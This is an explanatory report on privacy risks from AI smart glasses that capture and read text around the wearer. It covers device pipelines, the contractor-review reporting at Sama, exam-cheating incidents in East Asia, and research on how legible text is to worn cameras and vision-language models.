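# Privacy risks of always-on assistants that read text in the wearer's surroundings

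## What an always-on assistant sees, reads and sends

An always-on assistant is an AI assistant on a wearable device, usually a pair of glasses, whose camera or microphone stays ready all day. The wearer asks about something in view, and the assistant answers from a picture. Much of the useful information in an everyday scene is writing, such as signs, menus, prices and dosage labels. The same picture can show letters, bank cards and computer screens that belong to other people, and a model that can read a sign can often read those too.

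The devices are no longer rare. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites industry counts showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024. In each half of 2025, shipments were more than double those in the same half of 2024.

### Devices and capture modes

The French data protection authority, CNIL, sorts smart glasses into four types in *Smart glasses*, its 2026 compendium of the G7 privacy authorities' positions. Basic models handle calls and music, mostly without AI. Standard models, the most common on sale, add a voice assistant and can carry a camera. Augmented reality models add a built-in screen, and mixed reality models place three-dimensional virtual objects in the wearer's surroundings. For reading text, the camera matters far more than the screen. Meta's audio-only glasses, whose launch is covered in Giret's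 *Meta Announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio and New VR Glasses* (2026), cannot photograph a page. Makers are also trying pins and pendants, according to BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), and any of these with a camera raises the same problem as glasses.

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve representative products. Eight have 12-megapixel cameras, which can resolve small print. Most of the batteries hold 200 to 300 milliampere-hours, less than a twentieth of a typical phone's capacity, so the glasses cannot stream at full quality for long or run a large AI model. The heavy computation runs on a company's servers instead.

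The battery also limits how often the camera runs. In the simplest capture mode, the camera takes a single still picture, or frame, on request. The wearer says "Hey Meta, look and..." followed by a question, and the glasses send a photo to Meta's cloud, according to a Meta help page.

In a live session, the camera and microphone run continuously until the wearer pauses or stops them, and the wearer can ask one question after another without saying the wake phrase. Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses* suggests using live AI while cooking or tidying a room.

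Continuous sensing goes further, because the device captures without waiting for a question and the wearer may ask about the material hours later. No mass-market glasses from Meta do this yet, but an early-access feature and a reported prototype come closer. With the feature, autocapture, the glasses take a continuous series of low-resolution images and Meta's AI picks the moments worth filming. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* says sessions work best at 15 to 30 minutes. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds. At one photo every five seconds, they would take 5,760 photos in an eight-hour working day. Meta declined to comment on internal prototypes.

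### One frame, step by step

Suppose a wearer on a train looks up at a notice in a foreign language and asks for a translation. A hospital employee sitting under the notice has a patient's file open on a laptop, and the assistant's photo captures both the notice and the file. The employee is a bystander, meaning anyone near the wearer whose body, belongings, papers or screens may come into view. The patient, who is not on the train, is the subject of the text, meaning the person the captured words are about.

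Whether the text in a picture gets read depends partly on the software. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns text in a picture into characters that a computer can search and copy. A vision-language model takes pictures and words as input and answers in words, and it can read text without a separate OCR stage. Engineers can also choose where most of the processing happens. On-device processing runs on the glasses or the wearer's paired phone, without sending the picture to a company's servers.

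| Step | On the glasses or paired phone | On a company's server |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Always | Never |
| Cropping | Possible | Possible, if the whole picture arrives there |
| Reading | OCR or a small model | OCR or a large vision-language model |
| Transmission | Needed only if a later step runs on a server | Receives the picture, the text or both |
| Answer | Simple requests | Most open-ended questions |
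| Storage | Gallery photos and any local memory | Requests, pictures, answers and transcripts |
| Human review and training | Not in current practice | Yes |

*Lumos* (Shenoy, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes one version of this path. A full-size photo of about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels can take several seconds to reach the cloud. A thumbnail of 450 by 600 pixels arrives in a few hundred milliseconds, but even a human can't read small print in it. The glasses therefore send the thumbnail and, while it travels, read the text themselves from the full-size photo.

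Before reading any text, the glasses crop the picture. A small model uses clues in the thumbnail, such as a pointing finger or a hand holding a package, to find the region the wearer probably cares about. It then cuts out an area of about 1,000 by 1,300 pixels, roughly a ninth of the full picture. Shenoy and colleagues intended the crop to save computation and keep stray text from confusing the model, but it can also protect the neighbour on the train. If the wearer points at the notice and the crop excludes the laptop, the laptop leaves the glasses only as a blur in the thumbnail. But the patient's file goes on to the next stage if the laptop sits just below the notice or the model selects the bright screen by mistake.

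Lumos's software finds each word, recognises its letters and puts the words into reading order, producing paragraphs of plain text with their positions in the picture. On the researchers' own test photos the word error rate was 14.6%, about one error in seven words, which would leave most of a medical file understandable. Lumos runs this stage on every request, even when the question has nothing to do with text, because working out the wearer's intention first would take extra time. If a wearer asks about a houseplant, the software still reads any text in the cropped image.

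The recognised text, the thumbnail and the spoken question then go to a large model on a server. The OCR is local, but the glasses read the text in order to send it, so the arrangement as a whole is not on-device processing in the sense that matters for privacy. Meta's help page for its consumer glasses describes this step more simply, as sending a photo. It doesn't give the photo's resolution, so an outsider cannot tell from the page how legible the neighbour's screen would be.

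Shenoy and colleagues kept OCR separate because it worked better. Their model answered 52% of text questions correctly with the thumbnail alone and 80% with the recognised text added. Those figures are from 2024, and a system that sends a sharper picture can leave the reading to the vision-language model. Such a model converts the picture into visual tokens, lists of numbers that it processes together with the words of the question. It does not have to transcribe a neighbour's screen, but a user may still be able to get the content by asking about it. Because there is no separate OCR stage to turn off, some researchers try to change the model itself so that it cannot read text in pictures but keeps its other visual abilities, an approach called reading suppression in this report.

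Finally, the wearer hears a spoken translation of the notice, which may not reveal that the system has also read text on the laptop.

A live session gives an assistant many more chances to read surrounding text. *GLIMPSE* (Ramachandran, Arun and colleagues, 2026), which describes another Meta system, reports that OCR recognised 89% of words in 12-megapixel frames, 56% at 5 megapixels and under 20% at 3. Streaming video at 12 megapixels drains the battery, so the glasses examine two full-size frames a second, read selected ones locally and stream only low-resolution video to the server. They skip frames that are blurred, have no text in the region of interest or repeat the previous frame. This cut OCR work by about two thirds across 37.4 million frames from production video. At that rate, a half-hour session would still send about 1,160 of its 3,600 frames to OCR.

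Each reading reaches the server as a timestamped text record. Software there corrects errors, merges duplicates and keeps the records available during the session. When the wearer asks about a moment for which no reading exists, the software supplies the most recent earlier text. The model also receives frames from before the wearer began to speak. A glance at the neighbour's laptop can therefore leave a usable record of the file even if nobody asks about it. The design answered 72% of 208 test questions correctly, against 74% for full-resolution streaming, and used about half the power. Text also takes little bandwidth to send and little space to store, so engineers have a strong practical reason to turn scenes into text early.

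How long the material is kept depends on which feature took the picture. Ordinary photos for the wearer's gallery stay on the glasses and then the phone unless the wearer shares them (Meta, 2026). Photos taken to answer a question skip the camera roll, but Meta stores them, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, and the wearer can find the request, the image and the response in the phone app. Live sessions leave transcripts in the app, which the wearer can delete. Some other features, such as sending a photo by voice command, put a copy in Meta's cloud for 30 days, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. The wearer may not have chosen any of this very actively, since Meta switched on its AI camera features by default in spring 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025), and the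 neighbour has no access to the settings.

Engadget reports that contractors review and label some stored pictures to train Meta's AI systems. Meta acknowledges the review but stresses that it filters the data first. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that the filtering includes blurring faces, though sources in a Swedish newspaper investigation said that it does not always work. Even perfect face blurring would not hide what is on a laptop screen.

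### How text differs from a face

Redaction means blurring or masking part of a picture so that its content cannot be recovered. Manufacturers have applied it to faces first. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that Google's smart glasses include face redaction. Starting with faces makes sense, but text differs from faces in ways that make it hard to redact by the same method.

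A patient's file shows a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis outright, whereas most viewers learn little from a photograph of a stranger's face until someone recognises it or matches it against a database. Ramachandran and colleagues make the same point about designing assistants, arguing that text should get special treatment because names, quantities and identifiers often determine the exact answer.

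Text extracted by OCR is also easy to search, copy and act on. Meta's list of example commands includes pointing at a phone number and asking the glasses to call or message it. A password or card number is riskier still, because it may work for anyone who has it. The owner can change a password, unlike a face, but only after learning that someone has captured it.

The glasses can also capture information about people who aren't present. A neighbour who notices the glasses might tilt the screen away, but the patient whose details are on it has no chance to do so, and no reason ever to ask Meta or the wearer what they hold.

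Text is harder to redact than faces. A system can blur every face in the frame and still translate a notice, but if it blurs all the text, it has nothing left to translate. It has to separate the text the wearer wants from the text that could hurt someone. The first measure of success is recall, the share of sensitive items that the detector finds, because missing one line of a patient's file may be enough to reveal the diagnosis.

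A company could delete all its photos and still keep a complete transcript of the text in them. The CNIL compendium repeats long-standing advice from European regulators that companies should delete raw sensor data once they have extracted what they need. That is sensible for motion readings, but with text, the extract is the sensitive part. Under the reported plan for Meta's prototype, the company would not store raw footage or audio, but the patient's privacy would depend on what it stored instead.

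### Four different harms

The most familiar worry is deliberate spying, where the wearer uses the glasses to capture a neighbour's file. A phone camera can do the same, but holding it up makes the recording obvious. The CNIL compendium notes that glasses lack this cue. Manufacturers try to replace it with indicator lights.

In accidental capture, the wearer wants the assistant to read one thing, such as a notice, but the camera also records something else in the frame, such as a patient's file on a neighbour's laptop. A warning light does little here, because the wearer has no bad intention to deter and the neighbour may be looking at the laptop and miss the light. Consent does not fit well either. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that wearers may have agreed to let Meta review what they share, while bystanders in the picture have not. The patient is even less involved, since they appear only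 in the file.

When a company keeps the picture or its text on a server, contractors may see it, the company may use it for training, and a security failure may expose it. European data protection law places duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that keeps captures for its own training is very likely a controller. The wearer's position is less clear, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts people acting for purely personal or household purposes.

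Continuous sensing makes the harm from later searches much worse. *Don't View Google's Project Astra Through Rose Colored Glasses* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) recounts how a demonstrator at a Google event in May 2024 asked an assistant where she had left her glasses, and it could answer because it had been recording the scene all along. If the record includes text, a wearer could ask weeks later for a name that had appeared on a screen on the train. The wearer may have captured the name innocently and become curious later, or someone else may have got into the account and searched for it.

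These harms need different remedies. Yuan and colleagues expect future glasses to hold a growing personal memory, and they argue that keeping sensitive information on the device reduces the risk. Storing it there does reduce what the company can retain, but it does not protect the patient from the wearer, who would be carrying a searchable copy of the file.

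## Reported incidents involving captured text

Most of the reported incidents come from a data-labelling office in Nairobi and examination halls in East Asia. In each setting, a camera could capture text, software could read it automatically, and a person could look at the image. News coverage tends not to distinguish these three events, although evidence that one happened is often no evidence that the others did.

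### The investigation at Sama

TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Sama's staff labelled pictures, video and speech to train Meta's AI systems, and some of the material came from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. According to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*, the reporters interviewed more than thirty employees at different levels. One said, "If you start asking questions, you are gone," and all of them insisted on anonymity because they feared reprisals.

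Not everyone in the group had worked on the glasses. The reporters did not get into the annotation area or see the material, so the account rests on testimony. Former Meta employees in the United States, who had reportedly watched live annotation on several projects, gave it some support.

Workers who had seen footage from the glasses described visible text, as well as people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* mentions people holding up sensitive documents and bank cards, and Help Net Security also mentions bank cards visible in recordings.

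This is good evidence that people viewed the images, but weaker evidence about bystanders. A person who holds a bank card up to the glasses is probably the wearer or a companion, so many of the cards may have belonged to Meta's own customers. No public count exists of how many cards had legible numbers, and a coarse picture can show a bank card without showing its digits. Even so, Hall, a commentator whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in March, was less worried about the wearers than about everyone else in the frame.

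The reviewers' job makes it hard to keep text from them. UploadVR explains that these contractors rate whether the assistant's answer was useful or accurate. They can check an answer about a houseplant without seeing the face of the person next to it, but they have to read a letter to check whether the assistant read it correctly.

Meta's filter blurs faces and licence plates, and the company's statement mentions no other text. A former Meta employee told the newspapers that the face blurring sometimes fails in difficult lighting. Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers* also counts visible bank cards as blurring failures. But Meta may never have built the filter to find cards and letters, in which case a legible card does not mean that the filter malfunctioned.

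The newspapers asked Meta where the reviewed pictures came from, what kept sensitive material from annotators and how long the company stored recordings. They also asked whether workers abroad could see private recordings made in Sweden. After two months, a spokesperson in London sent a written statement that did not directly answer these questions. It described how data moves from the glasses to the phone app and referred to Meta's AI terms and privacy policy.

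WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* quotes a fuller answer that Meta gave The Telegraph. The company acknowledged that, to improve the glasses, contractors review some of what people share with Meta AI. Under Meta's terms of service, review "can be automated or manual", Fortune reported, so a wearer cannot tell from the terms how a particular picture was reviewed.

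Customers may learn little about this in the shop. When the reporters visited ten eyewear stores in Sweden, staff gave contradictory answers. Many believed that all data stays in the app, but the reporters found in their own tests that some of it leaves.

Less than two months after publication, Meta ended its contract with Sama. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that 1,108 employees received redundancy notices on 16 April 2026, and Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) attributes that figure to Sama. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama rejected this and said it had received no notice of any failure.

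Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who had spoken out, and Meta did not respond to the allegation. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a company dropping a supplier after an embarrassing leak, and no public evidence shows which explanation is correct. Whatever the reason, reviewers at other firms have seen what happened after Sama's staff talked to reporters, and may be less willing to speak out themselves.

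Human review seems to have continued after the contract ended. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026), published in August, describes contractors' review of content sent to Meta AI as current practice. The investigation also led the UK's data protection regulator to write to Meta, according to Outlook India. Fortune (2026) reports that it contributed to a class action in California, which was extended by an amended complaint on 31 August to include people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge.

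### Frames that nobody meant to share

According to UploadVR, such private pictures reached reviewers in Nairobi because wearers had asked the assistant about something in view. It says neither Meta nor its contractors look at ordinary photos and videos.

When Meta began introducing visual questions on its glasses in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before asking, and the glasses captured a frame only after those words. Meta relaxed this requirement in late 2024. The assistant now determines from the question itself whether it needs a picture, so "Hey Meta, translate this menu" is enough.

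The change made the assistant easier to use but accidental capture more likely. Accidental capture happens when the glasses mistake something in ordinary conversation for "Hey Meta" and the software then treats the next few words as a question about the scene. The second mistake was improbable under the old wording, because few people say "look and tell me" by chance. Under the new wording, a wearer who asks a spouse "what does this letter mean?" might trigger a capture. The glasses then photograph the letter and send the picture to Meta. If the exchange is among those Meta passes on for review, a contractor reads the letter too. UploadVR adds that with live AI, the accidental material can include video clips.

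A deliberate question can also send more than the wearer intends, as with the laptop under the notice on the train. Wearers can also forget that the glasses are recording. Gizchina retells one case from the investigation in which a man left his glasses recording in a bedroom, and his wife came in and undressed. The same lapse at a desk would capture any papers in view. The case fits poorly with UploadVR's explanation, under which nobody reviews ordinary video, because a recording left running sounds like ordinary video. It may, however, have been a live session. Meta never told the newspapers where the pictures came from, so accidental activation remains plausible, but there is no public figure for how many of the reviewed frames it accounts for.

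Meta's main defence is that photos and videos stay on the device unless the wearer shares them, but this does not address accidental activations, in which the wearer makes no choice. Gizchina reports that Meta keeps ordinary voice recordings for up to a year but deletes those from accidental activations after 90 days. The separate rule suggests that accidental recordings are routine, though it does not show how many come with a picture.

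Meta pointed out that the light on the front of the glasses always comes on when the camera is capturing, but the light does little to prevent accidental capture. UploadVR reports that wearers cannot opt out of human review and still use Meta AI. Apple made human review of Siri recordings opt-in after similar press reports in 2019, and Google lets Gemini users opt out.

### Exam papers as the target

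The exam cases are the clearest public record of people deliberately aiming worn cameras at text. They are closer to leaks than to spying on a neighbour's laptop, because candidates are allowed to read an exam paper but not to pass it on or get help with it.

On 16 February 2024 an 18-year-old applicant to Waseda University in Tokyo allegedly used camera glasses to photograph a chemistry paper and other tests. He then posted the photos on X to ask for answers, according to The Japan Times (2024). A Kyodo report in The Sun Malaysia adds that he had recruited several "online tutors" in advance and paid each a few thousand yen. Arab News Japan's *Univ. applicant referred to prosecutors over use of smart glasses* (2024) reports that police suspected him of obstructing the university's business and sent the case to prosecutors in May. He told police that he regretted it, and he did not get a place.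 That July the organisers of Japan's national entrance test announced a ban on smart glasses from the following January, according to The Star's *Use of ‘smart glasses’ banned in Japan’s common test for university admissions* (2024).

In the police account, the glasses captured the questions, and people rather than AI read and answered them. A later Japanese case also depended on people. In June 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Smart Glasses and Mini Microphones* covered the arrest of a 27-year-old student who had tried to impersonate another candidate at the TOEIC, an English test that many employers use in hiring. The student had brought smart glasses and a small microphone into the test centre, reportedly to leak answers as part of an organised scheme.

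By 2026, glasses on sale could supply answers themselves. That year, proctors in South Korea caught two people wearing AI glasses at TOEIC sessions on 10 and 31 May. The organisers voided both scores and barred both people from the test for four years, according to Herald Business. It is unclear how much of the exams the glasses read, if any. An official told Herald Business that proctors flagged the wearers near the start of each exam but waited until it ended to verify the facts, to avoid disturbing others. Financial News' *The Shape of Those Glasses Looks Strange* (2026) reports instead that proctors found the glasses before the exam began, so no questions leaked.

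In the same month, three candidates wore smart glasses to computer-based exams for technical qualifications in Seoul, Mokpo and Daejeon. The agency that runs the exams voided their results and filed complaints with the police. It asked investigators to find out what data the glasses held and whether the candidates had used them. Since nobody could tell by looking at the glasses whether they had captured the screen, the agency had to assume they had, and it discarded questions that might have leaked.

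The best evidence of automated reading comes from an entrance exam at National Taiwan University in late May 2026. Yang and Chin report in *First case of AI glass cheating caught in NTU entrance exams* that an applicant to the medical school wore a hat and thick-rimmed glasses, stared at the test for long stretches and gradually brought the paper closer. Supervisors found smart glasses concealed in the oversized frame, "piping hot" from use, and the university gave the applicant a null score. SBS Star's *Why a Hoodie in This Weather?* (2026) describes the exam as a biology test for the dentistry programme and reports that a preliminary check had found nothing wrong.

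Bringing the paper closer would help a camera resolve small print, and the heat suggests that the electronics had been working hard. This circumstantial evidence makes it likely that the glasses captured the page and that software read it, but the university did not publish what the device stored or sent.

Liu's *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* describes a trial at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which commercial glasses sent the questions of an undergraduate engineering exam to a language model and displayed its answers on the lenses. The result would have ranked among the top five in a class of more than 100. Researchers ran the trial themselves, so it shows that the glasses can be used to cheat but is not evidence that any candidate has used them that way.

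The use of smart glasses is hard to prove after the fact. During a physics paper in Taiwan's Advanced Subjects Test, a proctor noticed a student who seemed to be wearing them, but the student denied using them, according to Taiwan News. Lin and Madjar report in *College exam committee tightens smart glasses ban* that from the following August, the exam authority counts wearing or carrying smart glasses as a major violation, whether or not the candidate uses them.

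South Korea's education ministry has told regional offices to treat AI glasses as prohibited items in exam rooms, according to Jung's *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble to update exam* (2026). Some courts, schools and entertainment venues have also begun to ban the glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes, it’s harder to avoid creepy* (2026).

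The evidence for capture, automated reading and human viewing varies a good deal from case to case:

| Case | Capture of text | Automated reading | Human viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, Nairobi, reported February 2026 | Workers' testimony | Likely, if the pictures came from questions to the assistant | Workers' testimony; Meta acknowledges human review |
| Waseda, Tokyo, February 2024 | Police allegation | None reported | Police allegation |
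| TOEIC, Japan, reported June 2025 | Unclear | None reported | Unclear |
| TOEIC, South Korea, May 2026 | Not established | Not established | None reported |
| Technical exams, South Korea, May 2026 | Police asked to investigate | Not established | None reported |
| National Taiwan University, May 2026 | Likely | Likely | None reported |
| Advanced Subjects Test, Taiwan | Student denied use | Not established | None reported |

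These cases don't show how common such cheating is. Thomas Corbin, a lecturer at Deakin University in Australia who has studied smart glasses in assessment, told Liu that a few reported cases imply many more unreported ones, which is plausible but not supported by any count.

Detection also depends heavily on what the glasses look like. Jung describes guidelines at Chung-Ang University's medical college under which supervisors should watch for unusually thick frames and for candidates who keep touching their glasses. Samsung's AI glasses, unveiled in July 2026, have slim frames that are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Reported cases could therefore rise because supervisors are more watchful, or fall because frames are thinner, even if the amount of cheating stays the same.

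### Workplace papers, screens and bank cards

There appears to be no well-documented public case of someone using an AI assistant on glasses to steal text from a bystander's document, screen or bank card. The closest cases involve other cameras.

The US Department of Justice alleges that a couple photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months, capturing confidential information that belonged to Google and a second company. The night before they travelled to Iran in December 2023, one of them allegedly used a mobile phone to take about 24 photographs of the other's work screen, which contained the second company's trade secrets. The allegations describe capture by hand, with no mention of an AI assistant. Smart glasses would make this kind of copying quicker and less conspicuous. But the alleged copying that night depended on one defendant's access to the screen, whereas anyone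 sitting near a bystander's laptop can see what it displays.

Police in St Petersburg detained a 27-year-old accused of hiding a camera in the ceiling of a shopping mall to film people typing their PINs at a cash machine, according to ForkLog's *In Russia, a carder used a video camera to steal 12 million*. A device inside the machine copied the cards. A PIN is little use without the card, so a thief who watched the queue through smart glasses would also need the card or a copy of it. The number printed on the front of a card is more exposed, because a single legible picture captures all of it.

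Even the best-known demonstration of misuse with Meta's glasses, the 2024 student project I-XRAY, identified strangers from their faces rather than from anything written.

The lack of a documented theft is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Thefts on trains and in open-plan offices are harder to detect than cheating in exam halls, where proctors look for suspicious glasses. Someone whose card number has been photographed will see a strange payment on a statement, with nothing to connect it to a pair of glasses. One reason to expect few thefts of this kind is that most people already own a phone that can photograph the same text.

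Accidental capture is probably much more common than theft because it requires no motive, but nobody has published a rate for it. Liu reports that Meta sold more than seven million pairs of its glasses in 2025. If one pair in a thousand captured a stranger's legible document once a year, that would be about 7,000 documents a year, and their owners would have little chance of finding out about the capture.

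## Tests of what wearable cameras and models can read

A captured document exposes its subject only if a person or a model can read it in the image. Legibility depends first on how many pixels each letter covers, which is easy to estimate, and then on how well the software handles blur, odd angles and clutter, which requires testing.

### How many pixels a letter gets

Seen from the camera, a letter covers an angle roughly equal to its height divided by its distance, measured in radians. The camera spreads its pixels over its whole field of view, so:

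pixels per letter = (letter height ÷ distance) × (pixels across the frame ÷ field of view in radians)

A 12-megapixel photo, the usual size on current glasses, is about 4,000 pixels along its longer side. If the lens covers 100 degrees (1.75 radians) in that direction, each radian gets about 2,290 pixels. A printed letter 2 mm tall and half a metre away covers 0.004 radians, or about 9 pixels. At one metre it covers about 5 pixels. A 10 cm letter on a street sign 20 metres away covers about 11 pixels, and a 3 mm letter on a neighbour's laptop 80 cm away covers about 9.

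Real lenses differ from this simple formula in two ways that nearly cancel out. The first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses have an estimated field of view of 99 degrees along the diagonal, which has more pixels than the side. But a lens that keeps straight lines straight gives the middle of the picture fewer pixels per degree than the edges. With both corrections, the middle gets about 7% fewer pixels per degree than the formula predicts.

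In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) tested how tall text must be, in pixels, for vision-language models to read it. They recruited 244 people to film or photograph packaging, books and other everyday objects with their phones. In the videos, people walked backwards from the object, so the sharp opening frames showed the correct text for the blurry later ones. The models began to read less accurately when the text was about 20 pixels tall. On clean, computer-generated charts, most of the same models stayed accurate down to about 5 pixels.

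At half a metre, the 2 mm print has 9 pixels, which falls between these two figures. To give it 20 pixels, the wearer would have to bring it within 23 cm of the camera, which is consistent with the exam candidate in Taiwan gradually drawing the paper closer. But accuracy declines gradually below 20 pixels. Half the video frames in Tang and Shin's collection had text smaller than that, and the best general models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, still scored about 0.72 on the full test, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missing and invented words.

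A partial reading matters more for a medical letter than for a card number, because vision-language models use context to fill in words they can't make out, and a medical letter is full of predictable words. Context doesn't help with a card number, and one wrong digit makes it useless to a thief. Guessing can also lead the model to attribute something to the patient that the letter doesn't say.

### Blur, angle, zoom and repeated frames

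Blur matters a lot for a camera worn on the head. By the same arithmetic, if the wearer's head turns at 30 degrees a second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the picture smears by about 12 pixels, more than the height of the small print. In bright light, with an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the smear is about one pixel.

Feng, Ballem and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology*, compared first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses with an iPhone 15 Pro Max. They placed a board of warning notices and a street sign 1 to 7 metres away and scored how closely the OCR output matched the real text on a scale from 0 to 1. The phone's main camera averaged 0.967 and the glasses averaged 0.378 when the camera was still and the best of four OCR programs was used.

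This seemingly reassuring result for bystanders is a better guide to ordinary video than to full-size photos, because the test used video frames of 1,440 by 1,920 pixels, or less than 3 megapixels. A 12-megapixel photo has about twice as many pixels in each direction, and GLIMPSE, by researchers at Meta, found that OCR accuracy rises steeply over that range. Dedicated OCR programs also read degraded text poorly. On Tang and Shin's videos, two of the programs that Feng and colleagues used scored 0.296 and 0.162, compared with 0.728 for a small vision-language model trained on such material.

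For the walking tests, Feng and colleagues used a different OCR program, which had scored 0.343 on the glasses when they were still. When a volunteer walked towards the board, the glasses' average fell to 0.144, while the phone's main camera averaged 0.494. Walking faster made little difference to the glasses' score, perhaps because it was already so low.

The sign's position mattered far more. The glasses scored 0.296 when the sign was straight ahead, 0.104 when it started 15 degrees to the side and 0.030 at 30 degrees. Viewing a flat page from 30 degrees narrows its letters by only 13%, so foreshortening explains little of the drop. A more likely reason is that a sign off to one side moves towards the edge of the picture and out of it just as the walker gets close enough to read it. A neighbour's laptop on a train does not move out of the picture in this way, because both people are sitting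 still.

Optical zoom puts more pixels on each letter. The iPhone in the test has a 5x zoom, so a phone can still read a stranger's papers from much further away than the glasses can. Digital zoom adds no detail, but cropping a large photo can preserve detail, because many systems shrink large photos before the model reads them. *SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark discussed below, shrank each photo until its shorter side was 1,024 pixels. The table shows how this affects the text in a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and how much of the text's detail remains in a thumbnail 600 pixels long, the size that Meta's Lumos system sends to the cloud.

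| Text | Distance | Letter height in full photo | After shrinking to 1,024 pixels on the shorter side | In a 600-pixel thumbnail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm print | 0.5 m | 9 pixels | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 2 mm print | 1 m | 5 pixels | 2 pixels | Under 1 pixel |
| 4 mm digits, about the size on a raised bank card | 0.5 m | 18 pixels | 6 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 10 cm street sign | 20 m | 11 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |

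Shrinking the picture reduces the small print to below 5 pixels, the limit for reading even clean text. Ramachandran and colleagues note that models can recognise objects and layouts at much lower resolutions than reading requires, which is why some researchers treat low-resolution capture as a safeguard. But this protection works only if nobody keeps or crops the full-size original.

Software is more likely to read a line of text if it can examine several frames. If each frame had an independent one in five chance of yielding the line, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten frames would yield it. GLIMPSE examines two full-size frames a second, so ten frames would take five seconds. Real frames are not fully independent, because print that is too far away to read in one frame is usually too far away in the next. Extra frames help most with temporary problems, such as motion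 blur, glare or a passing hand.

Models also read degraded text substantially better when they can reason at length about the picture, which takes one to seven minutes per image. Tang and Shin gave each model only a single pass, because a wearer wants an answer within about a second, but someone going through stored pictures has time for the slower method.

Tang and Shin also trained two small open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on their videos. For text of 20 pixels or less, the larger one beat the best general models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra, by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Before this training, the models tended to read only the largest print. Afterward, they also read the fine print. In one example, chosen because the difference was large, smart glasses had photographed a web page on a monitor. The untrained models transcribed a single headline, while the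 trained ones also read the sidebar, the post and the next headline. Reading more of the text helps a blind wearer, but it also exposes more of what is on other people's screens in the background.

### Benchmarks of reading from worn cameras

To be useful, an assistant that reads text must find the right words and work out what they mean for the wearer. *EgoTextVQA* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 7,064 questions about 1,507 first-person videos. The outdoor videos come from car dashboards, and the indoor ones from Ego4D, a large collection of daily activities filmed with worn cameras. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and human annotators discarded about 70% of the drafts and corrected others. A typical question asks where to find a certain brand of biscuits. The model may use only what the camera recorded before the question.

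The best of ten models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 33.4% of the outdoor questions and 34.4% of the indoor ones correctly. People who took the same test got 43.1% outdoors and only 27.7% indoors, which was lower than the model's indoor score. The scores are an imperfect measure of reading ability because much of the indoor video was only 480 by 360 pixels, some answers required outside knowledge, and the scoring allowed only one correct answer even where several were reasonable.

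In follow-up experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that sharper frames raised the scores of all four models they tried on the outdoor questions. Adding text from a separate OCR program raised GPT-4o's outdoor score from 30.3% to 52.9%. When the researchers removed the video and gave GPT-4o only the question and the recognised text, it still scored 24.1%, about four fifths of its score with video alone, so the transcript held much of the information useful for answering these questions.

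Later results have improved slowly. Wong, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Egocentric Spatial Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added a description of where objects are in the scene and reached 33.7% indoors and 27.4% outdoors. Their reported gains of more than 8% are relative to the earlier score, and the increase is between 2 and 3 percentage points. *mmWalk* (2025) also reports improvements over a weak open model. Both papers built on older open models, and there appears to be no published score for a leading model of late 2026, so the benchmark's figure of about one third is a poor guide to what current assistants can do. Researchers trying to suppress text reading have also used EgoTextVQA to check whether their changes work.

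SUPERGLASSES more closely reflects the products on sale. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,422 photos with Ray-Ban Meta, Xiaomi and RayNeo glasses in places such as supermarkets, museums and stations, and paired each with a question and a checked answer. Among the models they tested without extra tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, answering 43.0% of the questions correctly. The researchers' own system, SuperLens, which can search the web, answered 44.1% correctly.

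This is mostly a test of knowledge and search. One question shows a shelf of Campbell's soup and asks which country the artist who painted the cans came from. A model that read every label correctly would still need to know about Andy Warhol to answer it. Translation questions depend more directly on reading, and GPT-4o scored 42.6% on them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.3%. But all the models received the shrunken photos, in which small print had lost about two thirds of its height, so they would probably score higher with full-size photos.

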